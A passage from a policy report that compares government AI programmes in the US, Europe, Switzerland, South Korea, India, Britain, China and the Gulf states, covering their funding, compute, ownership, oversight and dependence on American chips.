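| Programme | Goal | Public money | Who owns the models and compute | Who decides | Delivered |
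|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Double the productivity of American research in a decade | Over $5 billion | Teams usually keep their inventions; national laboratories and companies share computers | The Energy Department, within Congress's budget | A platform and 297 selected projects |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five data centres with about 100,000 chips each | Up to 17% of capital costs from the EU, and at least as much from host countries | Public-private consortia | The European Commission, member states and investors | Legal rules and 76 expressions of interest |
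| Switzerland's Apertus | An open model for research, business and public services | Part of a CHF 20 million initiative, plus supercomputer time | Public universities built the models, which anyone may copy; a public centre owns the computer | Researchers | Two models |
| South Korea's sovereign model competition | At least 95% of the performance of the world's best models | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) | Companies own the models; the state helps them get chips | The science ministry | Open models from several teams |
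| IndiaAI Mission | Indian models and cheap compute | ₹103.7 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years | Companies own the models and most of the chips | The electronics and IT ministry | Over 38,000 subsidised chips, and models from Sarvam AI |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Stronger British AI companies | Up to £500 million | Companies own the models; the state also owns supercomputers | A unit of the science and technology department | Support for start-ups and research data |

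### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to build a platform that would connect federal scientific data with AI models and supercomputers. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have since committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in kind, mostly as compute and access to models.

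Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on research each year. He and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by a single achievement. That is sensible for a programme covering fusion, biology and microchips, but it leaves Congress without a clear test. Economists don't agree on how to measure research productivity, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found that research mostly affects the wider economy 8 to 15 years later, so the decade could end before anyone knows whether the mission has worked.

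In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI in science, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It published a list of 26 scientific challenges in February 2026 and then invited teams to compete for $293 million. It received more than 5,000 proposals, the most ever for one of its funding competitions.

In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects for the Genesis Mission. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by non-profit organisations. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Further awards in October brought the department's total to 297, so fewer than 6% of the proposals succeeded. The department must still negotiate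 with the selected projects and can withdraw before it pays.

The October awards included $159 million for 12 larger projects, about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects to simulate an experimental fusion device, develop software that can run particle accelerators, and expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. None of the projects it describes is an attempt to build a system more capable than people at everything, despite the words "Super Intelligence" in the title.

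### Whether Genesis builds frontier models

The Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to science. Its researchers get advanced models through industry partners, so the companies that train frontier models still decide what those models can do and when to replace them. The government funds and coordinates the work but has little say over frontier training.

The mission does include some model-building. Gil listed "scientifically-tailored frontier models" among the results by which people should judge it, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In August 2026 the department also opened applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. A model that predicts how molecules fold or how plasma moves is not a frontier model in the general-purpose sense, even if it is the best of its kind.

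Ownership of the computers is mixed. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed with AMD, an American chip designer, to host machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. AMD and its partners would help pay for the machines, and both sides would share the capacity. The department announced a similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Such deals get computers built sooner than the annual budget would allow, but they make the government dependent on companies it regulates.

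Genesis's dependence on outside suppliers became awkward within months. In December 2025, Anthropic and 23 other organisations signed agreements to support the programme. In February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A scientist who had built a research method on Anthropic's models would have had to start again with another supplier's.

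MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, nearly 40 times what the White House wanted for the new office that would oversee Genesis. The administration asked for this money in a separate budget package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", because regular purchases would depend on a process with its own timetable and committees. If Congress approved the money, the Defense Department would have a far stronger claim than Genesis to be running a state frontier AI programme.

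### Congress and the $1.2 billion

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The Office of Management and Budget said the money would support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The funding would have come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law.

The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. Its report does not mention the office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Still, FASEB's *Washington Update* quotes the committee's chairman, Tom Cole, as saying that the bill supported the Genesis mission. AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, noted that the committee had asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure. The committee also offered the Energy Department's existing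 computing research programme $1.175 billion, about $70 million more than the White House had requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own draft on 12 November. FedScoop reports that this draft rejects the request too, and caps spending on Genesis work across three Energy Department offices at about $467.8 million. That is 39% of what the White House requested for the new office alone. The cap limits what officials may spend but does not guarantee them that amount.

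By late November Congress had not passed a final Energy Department budget for 2027. The department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil said the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

This has frustrated Gil, but it supports the programme's legitimacy. Genesis was created by executive order, so elected legislators had no vote on its founding, and a later president could end it by revoking the order. Legislators do, however, vote on its budget. Leaders of the wartime Congress hid the atomic bomb's funding from their colleagues, whereas members of both parties can read the Genesis budget request, ask what the money is for and offer less.

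Expert oversight is weaker now that the Energy Department has replaced six scientific advisory committees with one. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports doubts among scientists that the smaller body is equipped to plan the future of the physical sciences. A few generalists may be able to judge whether the platform works, but they are less likely to notice what a field like nuclear physics loses when money moves to AI.

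### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* says that most of the mission's early funding came from the department's regular budget, including money for work its Office of Science already supported, or from money that national laboratories set aside for their own research. Scientists whose fields have little use for AI could reasonably conclude that their share of the funding was shrinking.

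The 2027 request gives her more reason to think so. It would cut the Office of Science by about $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, and give the new AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the total for all the offices under Gil at $8.38 billion, a rise of only $116 million, so the new office would gain roughly what the Office of Science would lose. Biological and environmental research would fall by more than half, from $854 million to $396 million. The department's justification, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that this "reduces lower priority efforts while focusing support on the Genesis Mission".

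In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Two facts support him. The new office's money would have come from the infrastructure law, so cutting the Office of Science would not have paid for it directly. Congress also has not made the cuts, and the House committee would raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.5 billion and restore biological and environmental research to $800 million.

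His critics are right about the request, because the department linked the cuts to Genesis. It is harder to say how much money has already moved to Genesis, because a biologist who uses an AI model is still doing biology. An accountant could count her grant either as money lost to Genesis or as continued support for biology.

*Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Farren Isaacs, who designs genomes at Yale, learned in January that the government was ending the programme behind a grant he had hoped to renew. He then won Genesis funding because his laboratory was already developing AI for the same kind of work; a colleague without such a project would have had nothing to submit.

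Riddle also spoke to the historian Patrick McCray, who compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with the one Roosevelt sent to Vannevar Bush in 1944. Roosevelt wrote of a war against disease, while McCray found little about health in Trump's letter and much more about getting ahead of rivals. Aims like Roosevelt's are easier to defend to people who will never use a supercomputer.

### Europe's gigafactories and a "CERN for AI"

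The European Union has concentrated on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. In January 2026 the EU's governments changed the law so that its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, could support the gigafactories. Under the rules, private investors would pay most of the cost, and public users would get a share of the capacity in return for public money.

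A gigafactory would house chips for many customers but have no team responsible for training a frontier model. The Commission nevertheless described the plan as "akin to a CERN for AI". People who use that phrase usually want more than a shared computing facility. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for an institution with its own researchers, and put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. The EU's closest equivalent is RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science that started in November 2025 with €107 million, about one three-hundredth of the blueprint's budget. RAISE only pools computers and grants, so it avoids the disputes over model weights and military use that a shared frontier laboratory would face.

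The EU also funds models directly, on a modest scale. OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, has €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. If it succeeds, an Estonian or Portuguese ministry would have a model that works well in its own language and that no foreign company could withdraw, though few people would choose it for advanced software engineering.

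### Switzerland, South Korea, India and Britain

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights. The researchers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, training code, intermediate versions of the model and methods for reconstructing the data, so another laboratory could repeat the work. They excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, even if the request came after the text was collected. In the developers' own tests, Apertus did about as well as other fully open models, which are less capable than frontier models.

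South Korea set a more ambitious target and pursued it through a tournament. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test them about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. Scores out of 100 came from benchmarks (40 points), expert judges (35) and users (25). Teams also had to show that they had trained their models themselves.

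LG came first in January 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave LG's model, K-EXAONE, 32 points on its general index, which placed it seventh among models with published weights. The leading American models then scored about 50. LG preferred another comparison, in which K-EXAONE reached 104% of the average score of an Alibaba model from 2025. Both results can be accurate, but only the Artificial Analysis score is much help in judging progress towards the ministry's target of 95% of the performance of the world's best models.

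India subsidises compute for approved companies, which pay an average of about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar, to rent chips. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, from 67 applicants to build a national model, and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The state's reported stake in Sarvam was still a prospect when Kalash wrote.

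Britain's Sovereign AI Unit works much like an investor. Its task is to help British companies grow by giving them money, data and computing time, and its chair, James Wise, is a venture capitalist. The government separately paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, which opened fully in July 2025. The government relies on foreign-owned firms for frontier models and has signed cooperation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These agreements may give officials early knowledge of new models, but they do not give the government a vote on what the companies train.

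### How far behind the machines are

Compute is a rough common measure of how far each programme is from the frontier. Berg and Ho assume a 100-day training run at 40% of top speed. On those assumptions, a machine with *N* H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, can train a model with *N* × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ FLOP. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares these results with Berg and Ho's figures for GPT-4 (2023) and Grok 3 (2025).

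| Machine or model | Chips | Training compute, FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, as trained | Up to 4,096 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Sarvam's allocation | 4,096 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer | About 24,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 0.2 |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 16 | 0.9 |

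These figures overstate what the public machines could do, because each has hundreds of other users and no government would give one team the whole computer for 100 days. A gigafactory with newer chips, which are two or three times as fast, would do better than the table shows. But if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 64 times the size of Grok 3's after three years, and even a faster gigafactory would be far behind.

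Developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute every year, so a model trained today with GPT-4's compute can be much better than GPT-4. Public programmes also benefit from methods that companies and universities publish. Their models therefore lag less in usefulness than in training compute, especially for translation or routine office work. They still lag far behind in the capabilities that worry governments most, such as breaking into networks.

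### What published models let outsiders check

South Korea's competition is the best evidence that openness can help hold a state programme to account. Soon after the teams released their models, outside developers compared the weights with those of Chinese models and found that Naver's image-processing component was almost identical to Alibaba's. Naver admitted using Alibaba's component but argued that this was normal engineering. The ministry decided that the model failed its independence test and dropped Naver after the first round. It also dropped NC AI, because of its score.

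Another critic accused Upstage of copying from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage invited him and others to a public session, where it showed records of its own training run, and he apologised for not checking the claim enough before making it. In both cases, people with no official role examined what public money had supported, and they reached different conclusions. They could do this only because the companies had offered more than a chat window.

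Apertus goes further because outsiders can also study how the researchers chose and filtered the data. This meets much of Lazar's demand that competent citizens be able to find out how a system works. Apertus also gives website owners some say over the use of their writing, which neither a dividend nor a tax on AI companies would do.

Published weights do not show how a particular office uses a model, or why a government funded one team over another. The victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme needed to know which rule the government was applying to them, and they could not have learned this from an open model if the benefits agency did not disclose how it was using it. A public programme therefore needs records of its decisions as well as its training runs.

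Publication is also irreversible. The Swiss researchers could accept that because Apertus is too weak to do much damage. If a public laboratory built something like Mythos, publishing it would give attackers a powerful tool. These programmes have so far avoided the conflict between accountability and security largely because their models are behind the frontier.

### Foreign chips

Governments often describe these programmes as sovereign, meaning that no foreign power can switch them off. All six rely on chips from American designers, mostly Nvidia, and on Taiwanese manufacturing. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, including about 50,000 for government-backed computing. The chips would greatly enlarge South Korea's computing capacity and tie it more closely to one supplier.

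The United States may restrict chip exports even to friendly countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. South Korea and Britain were among 18 exempt partners, but Switzerland, India and several EU members were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A Swiss or Polish minister could reasonably conclude that access to compute depended on decisions in Washington that her voters had no say in.

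Owning the chips and the weights still gives a country some protection. If exports stopped, Switzerland could keep running Apertus on machines it already has, while a country that rented a model from an American company could lose access immediately. Neither country could easily train a competitive successor, so public AI does more to protect existing services than to keep a country competitive.

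### Choosing national champions

A government that backs one company gives it an advantage over domestic rivals, whose taxes help pay for its chips. South Korea handled this better than most governments. It published its criteria, started with several companies and removed one of the country's largest technology firms under a rule it had announced beforehand. It then reopened a place for another team and chose the start-up Motif Technologies in February 2026.

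The tournament still favoured companies that could already train large models, so two of the three teams that survived the first round belonged to big business groups. Its rule on independence may also have rewarded national pride more than quality. If the best available image component is free and Chinese, a hospital might prefer a Korean model that includes it. The ministry had a fair reason to reject such components, since the purpose was to build skills at home, but users will be somewhat worse off as a result.

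Canada held no such contest before it promised to buy shares in Cohere, and India would move closer to Canada's position if it took the stake in Sarvam. As part-owners, both governments would find it harder to admit that a rival's model was better. Britain spreads its money over several start-ups, so one failure would matter less. But the unit needs clear rules on conflicts of interest, because investors and founders in a small industry tend to know one another.

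Genesis spreads its grants most widely, with projects in all 50 states. That makes a single failure harmless and gives many members of Congress a local reason to keep funding the programme, as NASA's contracts once did. However, the programme relies on a small group of suppliers. Professors can apply for grants in open competition, but no similar competition decides whose models and chips they will come to depend on.

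## State direction of AI in China and the Gulf

China's leading models also come mostly from private companies, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to them. But the Chinese government has many more ways to influence its developers than South Korea or Switzerland has. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Yu's *China's Approach to AI* (2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism", which suits a system where several laboratories compete within limits that officials set.

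### Plans and targets

China's legislature passed the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since today's AI methods became popular and the United States restricted chip exports. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government will expand the national computing network, study the feasibility of very large AI clusters and strengthen the registration of algorithms. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence in only one phrase, which promises "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", and sets no date for achieving it and no target for model capabilities.

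In translation, the plan calls for "unconventional measures" in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It lists AI models in the next section, among subjects for ordinary research support. The government therefore seems to consider securing the tools and parts that foreigners can withhold more urgent than building the best model. Some press coverage made the plan sound more like a crash programme. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says that China pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology.

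The other main text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It addressed these instructions to ministries and provincial governments, so they bind officials and affect laboratories only indirectly. For example, The Cairo Review reports that the commission supervising centrally owned companies has since pushed them to build more computing capacity and support AI projects in their industries.

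### Money and computing power

Private investors have become scarce in China, and the state has largely replaced them. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the data provider Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The money comes through national funds, city governments, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten annually before 2018, according to PitchBook data in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026).

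State direction can involve very little ownership, as DeepSeek shows. The company had long refused outside money, but in June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The company registry then listed the national AI industry fund's stake at about 0.28% (Eastmoney, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*).

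DeepSeek never announced the round, but a luggage maker's stock-exchange filing implied that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan (AsiaOne, *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*). At that valuation, the state fund's stake was worth about 980 million yuan, or $145 million. The stake is too small to outvote other investors, though the undisclosed terms might include other rights. The state's share may have grown since, because The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in a much larger round in October.

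State-owned telecom companies also build data centres that private developers can rent. In 2024, China Mobile opened one in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, with about 20,000 AI chips and a stated capacity of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, a 100-day training run there could use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4. Whoever allocates this capacity can favour one laboratory over another. RAND researchers describe the allocation of AI chips to Chinese companies as inefficient, so the government does not necessarily use this power well.

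Officials have also tried to influence which chips the laboratories use. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Training runs on those chips kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training. The report relied on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, the officials' encouragement delayed one of China's best laboratories by several months.

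### Registration and procurement

Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to test their models on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

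The search company Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, when regulators approved the first group of services. Approval is now routine. beppegrillo.it's *Il Registro degli Algoritmi e Supermind*, an Italian blog post that relays Wired's reporting, counts about 3,739 registered tools by April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. Registration lets the state veto a release in China but gives it no say over training, and models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad are exempt.

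The regulator can also investigate laboratories after approval. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Purchasing rules are less visible but may have more effect on the industry. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises to buy more "independently innovated products" and encourages agencies to rent computing power. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Chinese chip makers now have 41% of the domestic AI chip market, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers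 to get permission*, which cites the research firm IDC. American export controls also helped them, so the figure does not measure the effect of the purchasing rules alone.

### The Communist Party inside firms

The Chinese Communist Party's rules require a branch in any workplace with at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. A branch may do little more than hold meetings, or it may advise management on what the government wants.

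ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the popular Chinese chatbot Doubao, is the best-documented case of state direction at a company that now builds AI. In April 2018 regulators closed its joke-sharing app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. In 2021 a state-linked investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 1% holding can therefore bring more influence than its size suggests, much like the US government's golden share in US Steel.

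Both events concerned what ByteDance published. There is no well-documented case of a party committee deciding what an AI laboratory should train. But these committees don't publish their minutes, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

### Staff and foreign deals

In 2026 China began requiring some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before travelling abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State companies have long held their executives' passports, but such limits are unusual at private firms. By late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, InternetUA reports.

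These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the ministry did not comment. However, the State Council has published related rules, which took effect on 15 September. People who break the regulations on technology exports may now be barred from leaving China, and those who commit offences abroad may have to stay in the country for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

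The government also controls who may buy the laboratories. Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a company that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. According to JawaPos, strategically important AI companies have needed approval since April 2026 before they accept American investment.

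### Whether China has a secret central project

According to The Cairo Review, American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as nationalised in all but name. A stronger claim is that Beijing is secretly running a single project to build AGI. The evidence offered for this is mostly indirect, but the claim matters because advocates of an American project often justify it as a response to China's.

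There is good evidence that China can run a large technical programme in secret. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret, state-coordinated effort in Shenzhen to copy the machines that print the most advanced chips. Some of those involved called it China's Manhattan Project, and its engineers reportedly worked under false names. But the programme was for chip-making equipment rather than AI itself, and the Five-Year Plan allows unconventional measures for goals of that kind.

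Mondo's *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*, relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a Chinese national computing network that began operating in December 2025, a month after Trump announced the Genesis Mission. The network connects more than 30 institutions, and AI agents plan and run simulations for over 1,000 users. It resembles Genesis more than a hidden AGI laboratory, because state media announced it and its purpose is scientific research.

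A simpler explanation for the travel restrictions than a secret project is that China fears losing its best engineers, though the restrictions would make sense in either case. American companies offer leading researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China merges its developers beside a nuclear power station in 2026, but nobody has found such a site.

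The visible behaviour of the laboratories counts against a merger. DeepSeek turned to investors because it needed money for computing capacity, and it now hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that Zhipu, a rival, plans to spend the proceeds of its stock-market listing on the same goal. A government that had secretly pooled the country's chips and researchers would have little reason to let the laboratories compete for both. Trump has also said that Beijing mostly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants them to develop their own. If so, Beijing is accepting slower progress now for more independence later, which would be strange during a crash programme.

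China could still have a smaller secret project at a military institute. A frontier project would be harder to hide because it would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and people would notice if those researchers were missing from private laboratories. Public evidence suggests that China steers competing AI firms and has a secret programme for chip equipment, but it does not prove that China has a secret central AGI project.

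### Why Beijing might prefer steering, and when it might stop

The Cairo Review argues that a state takeover would make the laboratories less useful because they depend on young engineers, quick product cycles, paying customers and contact with researchers elsewhere. A nationalised laboratory could have all the state's computing power and still fall behind if its best people left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials. Government policy is consistent with this. The State Council encourages firms to keep staff with shares and stock options, and the Five-Year Plan gives companies that lead national research projects more freedom to choose their technical methods.

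The travel restrictions complicate the argument that the risk of losing researchers is supposed to deter Beijing from seizing a laboratory. An American researcher who disliked a government takeover could join another company, perhaps abroad, while a Chinese one might not get permission to leave the country. But keeping researchers in China doesn't make them work well, and they could still move to another Chinese firm. The restrictions may also persuade ambitious students to emigrate before they become important enough to be stopped, so Beijing is already taking some of the risk of losing talent.

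The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which it might go further:

1. A laboratory becomes indispensable and resists guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model causes a serious cyber or biological incident, social unrest, or a political embarrassment that censors cannot contain.
3. A war or crisis over Taiwan begins, or sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
4. An American or allied laboratory reaches a dangerous capability while China still depends on firms whose interests differ from the state's.
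5. Laboratories escape control over computing by using foreign data centres, cloud services or investors.

Even then, officials would probably begin with stricter licences, compulsory access to models, control over chip allocation, and direct orders. These are one analyst's judgements, not Chinese policy, but the Manus case fits the last condition fairly well. When Manus moved abroad and sold itself to an American buyer, Beijing cancelled the sale and reportedly kept two founders in the country, but it did not take over the business.

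### The United Arab Emirates

Gulf governments need fewer of these instruments because rulers and their funds own the main developers. Kalash describes this as building AI through sovereign wealth.

Abu Dhabi has two main AI developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon models and publishes their weights. G42 is a company whose shareholders include the state fund Mubadala. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024 and which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. One man can therefore act for the owner, a major customer and the security services, and no elected parliament can question him.

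The Falcon models were impressive for a country of about ten million people. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Apertus, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. The institute used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Later Emirati models have been smaller. K2 Think, which G42 and a state university released in 2025, was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it was only partly sovereign.

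Much of the money now goes into data centres. In May 2025 G42 and American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about two-thirds of what the national project Berg and Ho describe would need. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, were to operate the first gigawatt.

Abu Dhabi's royal family can decide what G42 trains, but the United States can limit the size of its models by controlling which chips the UAE may import. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed under US pressure to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments reportedly discussed exports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's first large licence, granted that November, allowed the equivalent of 35,000 chips and came with security and reporting conditions.

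### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has concentrated most of its AI effort in one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. He chairs both Humain and its owner, the Public Investment Fund, which manages more than $900 billion. Humain took over ALLaM, a family of Arabic models started by the state's data and AI authority, and released a chatbot based on a version with 34 billion parameters. ALLaM is meant to handle Arabic dialects and local customs better than foreign models do, an easier goal than matching frontier models.

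Humain's computing plans are much more ambitious than its models. It has spoken of 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2034 and of several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The November 2025 licence allowed it 35,000 chips, the same number as G42. Saudi Arabia has enough money to build a frontier laboratory, but it would still need to attract the researchers and obtain American permission for the chips.

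### What the governments claim and what outsiders can check

| Government | How it justifies its programme | What outsiders can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Growth, security, self-reliance and benefits for everyone | Official plans, company registries, many models' weights | Party meetings, reasons for refusing registration, the travel list |
| United Arab Emirates | An economy less dependent on oil, and technology under national control | Falcon's weights and technical reports, American licences, partners' disclosures | Most of G42's finances, and how the ruling family makes decisions |
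| Saudi Arabia | The same economic aim, and AI that serves Arabic speakers | The fund's annual reports, Humain's products | The terms of most chip deals, and the options the crown prince rejected |

Outsiders can check claims about technology much more easily than claims about public benefit. Engineers can test a published Chinese model against an American one, and anyone can ask the Chinese model about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square to see how censorship affects its answer. The State Council promises that "all people" will share in AI's benefits, but Chinese workers have no independent unions to report whether they do. The council also doesn't define the smart devices and agents in its 70% target, so officials could meet the target by defining those terms broadly.

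The Gulf governments' claim to national control of AI is weaker than their claim to economic diversification, because they depend on American chips and partly on American operators. Diversification can at least be measured, although the public would learn of a failure mainly from the funds that made the investments. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, so even a programme that enriched every citizen would leave out most of the population.

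### How Chinese observers read American control

Chinese analysts see the American government taking control of American AI laboratories. According to The Cairo Review, they treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the work of Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security demands. Other facts support this reading. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, the Biden administration used a defence law to obtain reports from developers, and American executives have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. People who believe that the laboratories serve the state may read these comparisons as statements of government intent.

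The Cairo Review does not name these analysts, so it is hard to know how widely Chinese officials share their view. The view also omits that Anthropic sued and persuaded a federal court to block one of the two designations. DeepSeek seems unlikely to be able to win a similar case against the Chinese army.

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, but American officials infer that they are. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied. Chinese military purchasing notices mention DeepSeek, but an army can download a published model without the developer's help.

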